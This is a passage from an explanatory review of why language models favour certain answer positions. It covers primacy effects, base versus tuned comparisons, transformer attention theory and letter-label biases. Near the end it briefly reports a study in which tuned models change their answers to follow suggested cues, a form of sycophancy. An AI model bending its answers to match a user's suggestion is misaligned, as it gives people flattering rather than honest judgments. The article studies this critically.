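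Wang and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT had inherited this habit from human-labelled data. They compared it with a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, and the classifier's answers never changed. But such a classifier has a fixed output for each label and doesn't read a list, so order can't affect it. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT favoured the number 2 rather than second place. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) points out that low numbers are more common in text than high ones.

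### Comparisons with a base model

In *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025) compared four base models with their tuned versions on questions with 54 to 150 options. They moved the right answer through every position and measured accuracy at each one. From plots of the results, they concluded that tuning consistently strengthens the primacy effect.

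The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes the opposite for Salamandra, a family of multilingual models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The developers asked the models each four-option science question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Their primacy score compares how often a model chose option A with how often it chose B or C, and zero means no difference. The tuned versions had received instruction tuning but no preference tuning.

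The table shows results from both studies. For the Llama and Mistral models, it gives the percentage points of accuracy gained on the 150-option questions when the right answer moved from its original place to the top of the list. For Salamandra, it gives the primacy score on the easier science questions.

| Model | Tuning | Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction and preference | Gain in accuracy | 23 | 39 |
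| Llama 2 13B | Instruction and preference | Gain in accuracy | 38 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction and preference | Gain in accuracy | 16 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | Gain in accuracy | 36 | 29 |
| Salamandra 2B | Instruction | Primacy score | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Salamandra 7B | Instruction | Primacy score | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Raimondi and Gabbrielli's figures are more mixed than their conclusion suggests. After tuning, the gain was larger in two models and smaller in two, and the average stayed at about 28 points. The models also differed greatly in accuracy. Base Llama 2 7B answered only 3 percent of the questions correctly in the original order, compared with 12 percent for its tuned version. When measured in log-odds, which account for such differences, the effect also fell in Llama 2 7B, and only Llama 3 8B showed a clear increase, from 0.81 to 1.06. These figures compare just two placements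 of the right answer, while the plots cover all of them, so they don't refute the conclusion, but they make it doubtful that tuning has a consistent effect.

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker still. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that tuning exposes models to human habits, such as annotators favouring early options, but they did not study annotators or separate instruction tuning from preference tuning. Meta tuned both Llama 2 chat models with RLHF for the same release, yet the gain rose in one and fell in the other. If raters had taught these models to favour early options, both would probably have changed in the same direction. The primacy effect in the tuned Llama 3 8B was also stronger with 150 options than with 54, even though raters typically compare only two answers.

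Salamandra's smaller base model chose A so often that it may hardly have been answering the questions, like base GPT-3 in the decoy experiment. The developers write that recency effects shrank with tuning, but their table shows the recency score rising from 0.10 to 0.26 in the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.09 in the larger one. This score compares D with B and C, and it rises whether a model favours D or avoids it. Since the models chose B more often than D, the developers interpret the score as another sign of primacy. Instruction tuning seems to have stopped the smaller model from overusing A but not from avoiding D.

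A third study also found that tuning reduced a preference for certain options, though it didn't start from a clean base model. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 practice questions for the American bar exam, with answers and explanations. They measured bias as how often a model chose an option minus how often that option was right. Before this training, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. Llama 2's preference had nearly disappeared after 75 to 125 questions per area of law, and Llama 3's preference for D also shrank.

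Fernandes and colleagues describe their Llama 3 as already instruction-tuned, and they used no preference data. Their training on exam questions also differs from the tuning that produces a chatbot, because it directly teaches the model that any of the four letters can be right. Tjuatja and colleagues' survey experiment did compare base models with chat versions tuned by RLHF, but its evidence about answer order was weak.

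In several of these studies, order effects were stronger when a model was worse at the task. Llama 2's average accuracy on the bar exam rose from 18.5 to 36.8 percent as its bias toward answer C weakened. ChatGPT was most sensitive to order on the datasets that were hardest for it. Smaller AI judges also tend to have stronger position bias.

Base models that can do a task may show little order effect. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) had base models choose the better of two options, then swapped A and B. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points on average, although it fell from 68.5 to 59.9 percent in Qwen3 14B. The average could understate the bias if the better option was sometimes A and sometimes B before the swap, because a model that favours A would then gain accuracy on some questions and lose it on others.

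### The favoured position can change

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the position a model prefers can depend on how good the options are. The comparisons so far assume that a model has one preferred position, which tuning strengthens or weakens. Yin et al. asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the strongest job applicant or the best paint colour for a child's room. The options came in four levels of quality, and the models saw each pair of similar-quality options in both orders.

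All three models favoured the first option when both were very good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which they switched varied. With CVs, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only at the highest quality level, while Llama 3 did so at the top two. When the researchers offered three colours, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one at one quality level. At another level, Llama 3 chose the first and last equally often and never the middle.

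These effects were very strong when the models always gave their most probable answer. For each of the twelve pairs of colours (four levels for each of three models), the model chose the same position at least 98 percent of the time. It may have chosen by position only because it had no preference between the colours. To find out, Yin and colleagues increased the randomness of the answers and asked repeatedly. In eight of the twelve pairs, the model then chose one colour significantly more often than the other.

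They explain this with an example in which a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. If the model always picks the higher total, it picks whichever option comes first, so its choices don't reveal that it slightly prefers b. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's value, the model picks a 62.5 percent of the time when a comes first, but picks b 87.5 percent of the time when b comes first, which reveals the weak preference. Such cases are probably less common in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected pairs in which neither option consistently won.

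*Fragile Preferences* includes no base models, so it can't show whether tuning causes order effects, but it does complicate the comparison between base and tuned models. Tuning may change which options a model considers good, which could switch the preferred position without changing the model's sensitivity to order. The comparison can also mislead if researchers use probabilities for the base model but only the single most probable answer for the tuned one, because a slight lean can then look like an extreme bias in the tuned model.

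The prompt can also greatly change the strength of an order effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found a primacy effect in Google's Gemma 4 that was about five times as strong with one version of the prompt as with another. Researchers often give tuned models a chat format that base models don't use, and a difference this large could easily hide an effect of tuning or be mistaken for one.

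### Attention that only looks backwards

Order effects could also come from a model's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a process called attention lets every token gather information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. In models that generate text, a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore draw on the first one, but no other token can draw on the last.

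Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this imbalance builds up from layer to layer. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $t$. The share of token $i$'s information that comes from token $j$ is then an entry in the product of these tables:

$$P^{(t)}_{ij}=\big(A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}\big)_{ij}$$

Under these assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text contains. Earlier tokens reach the end of the text both directly and through all the tokens in between.

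Real models don't behave this way, partly because of residual connections, which preserve each token's existing information and add the result of attention to it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended the calculation by replacing each $A^{(t)}$ with a mixture:

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}$$

Here $I$ leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on attention. The effect appears even with three tokens, if each attends equally to every token available to it. The table shows how much of the last token's information comes from the first, middle and last tokens.

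| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Half attention, half residual (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With residual connections, two layers are enough for the middle token to have the least influence. Researchers have found that large models similarly make less use of information in the middle of a long text than at either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the calculated and measured influence of each token across 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average discrepancy was 0.09, against 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections.

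Position encodings, which tell the model where tokens are relative to each other, usually favour nearby tokens. In one common type, the attention score falls by an amount $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that, after $t$ layers, the most influential token is about this far back:

$$x^{*}=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With $m=0.1$, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 380 after 40. More layers therefore shift influence towards the start of the text, and a stronger position encoding shifts it towards the end.

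Wu and colleagues checked the theory by training small networks on an artificial matching task that involved no human text or judgment. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a final query. The match was equally likely to be in any position during training, but the networks still did better when it came early, and those with more layers had a stronger bias. The training data could also create order effects. When the match was always the first or last item in training, networks with position encodings came to favour both ends.

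Attention may not be necessary for a primacy effect. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads strictly from left to right, to recall lists, and it recalled the beginning best. A version of T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, showed no primacy effect. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* also found primacy in another type of network that reads in order, using an artificial memory task to rule out bias inherited from people.

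These theories concern how much information reaches the end of the prompt, not which option the model chooses. A model that draws more heavily on the first option might favour it if it is good and reject it if it is bad. That would fit the switch in *Fragile Preferences*, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that models compare each option with a standard learned in training, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

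### A preference for the letter "A"

In multiple-choice tests, the first option is usually labelled "A", so a model might choose it because it comes first or because "A" is a common token in text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. It notes that this test can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, since D is always last. The Salamandra and bar exam results have the same limitation.

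Researchers can separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position by changing the labels, as Huang did with yes-or-no questions, or by removing them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) removed the letters in a different task, where models write multiple-choice questions and decide where to put the right answer. With letters, Llama models often put it at A, and almost all models underused D. Without letters, the preference for first place became stronger, so the letters had apparently weakened a position bias, at least in this task.

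Models may also learn positional habits from the way people arrange options. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test in which several options can be right, found more selection bias after the options were shuffled. The paper suggests that models learn such habits from training data in which the answers always come in the same order. A model could learn these habits from web pages in pretraining or from example answers in instruction tuning, neither of which requires people to compare two responses.

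### What each explanation predicts

Several of these causes can operate at once, but they make different predictions about what happens when developers tune a base model.

| Cause | Base model | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in one direction, position encodings | Has an order effect | Still has it, but stronger or weaker as the weights change |
| Preference for common letters or numbers | Favours "A" or "1" | Still does, unless trained on balanced questions; no effect once the labels are gone |
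| Difficulty with the task | Strong effect on hard questions | Weaker effect as accuracy improves |
| Less varied answers after tuning | Slight lean | Same lean, but much more often |
| Raters' position bias | No effect from this cause | Effect appears at preference tuning, in the direction the raters favour |

Difficulty explains the sharp fall in Salamandra's primacy score better than raters' biases do, because no raters were involved. Less varied answers and raters' biases could each explain an increase such as the one in Llama 3 8B. The architectural explanation is harder to test with these comparisons because it allows for a change in either direction. Its firmest prediction, that base models also have order effects, is correct.

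There is also more direct evidence that base models already keep track of order. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), researchers gave models several facts, then edited the internal signal for a fact's place in the sequence to make the model answer with a different fact. With the same prompt, the edit worked 67.3 percent of the time in base Qwen2.5 1.5B and 69.6 percent in its tuned version. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 41.9 percent for the base model and 54.8 percent for the tuned one. The one large difference among the Qwen models came from the chat format rather than the tuning. A model needs some such signal before it can favour a position, though keeping track of order isn't itself a bias.

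Tuning has a much larger effect on some other biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's choice. In four of five model families, the cues changed the base model's choice only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as the tuned model's. This result may not hold for order effects, because a suggested answer, unlike the order of a list, resembles an instruction, which tuned models have learned to follow.

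The raters' explanation makes the most specific prediction, but none of these studies tests it properly. A proper test would compare the same model just before and just after preference tuning, as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotypes. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's Llama comparisons combine preference tuning with instruction tuning, while Salamandra and the bar exam models had no new preference tuning.

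### Why a resemblance to people isn't enough

People and language models both often favour the first item in a list, but they could do so for different reasons, so the similarity doesn't show that models learned the preference from people. According to Krosnick and Alwin, people reading a list may tire or stop at the first option that seems good enough. A transformer processes the whole list before it answers, and its architecture can produce this preference without any human data.

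Even if a model learned primacy from people, it may not have learned it from raters. Writers often put the most important item first, so a model could learn from ordinary text that early items tend to be better. Raters may not even favour the first answer, since those in HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second slightly more often.

A better test is whether models and people respond alike when the circumstances change. *Fragile Preferences* provides evidence of a partial match. If people stop at the first acceptable option, their primacy effect should fade when every option is poor. The models also stopped favoring the first option in that case, but stopping early doesn't explain why they then preferred the last option, or sometimes the middle one.

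Other results differ more clearly from those in humans. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using descriptions that listed either the good or the bad qualities first. Gemini tended to prefer candidates whose bad qualities came first, whereas Asch's students formed better impressions when the good qualities came first.

In people, the effect of order can depend on whether they update their beliefs as each piece of evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the timing of the question had opposite effects on models and people. If models had simply copied human order effects, timing should have affected both in the same direction.

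Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. Heavier preference tuning might be responsible, but so might extra layers, which, in Wu and colleagues' theory, strengthen the bias towards early text. Developers usually change the architecture, pretraining data and tuning between generations, so researchers can't tell from the trend alone which change is responsible.
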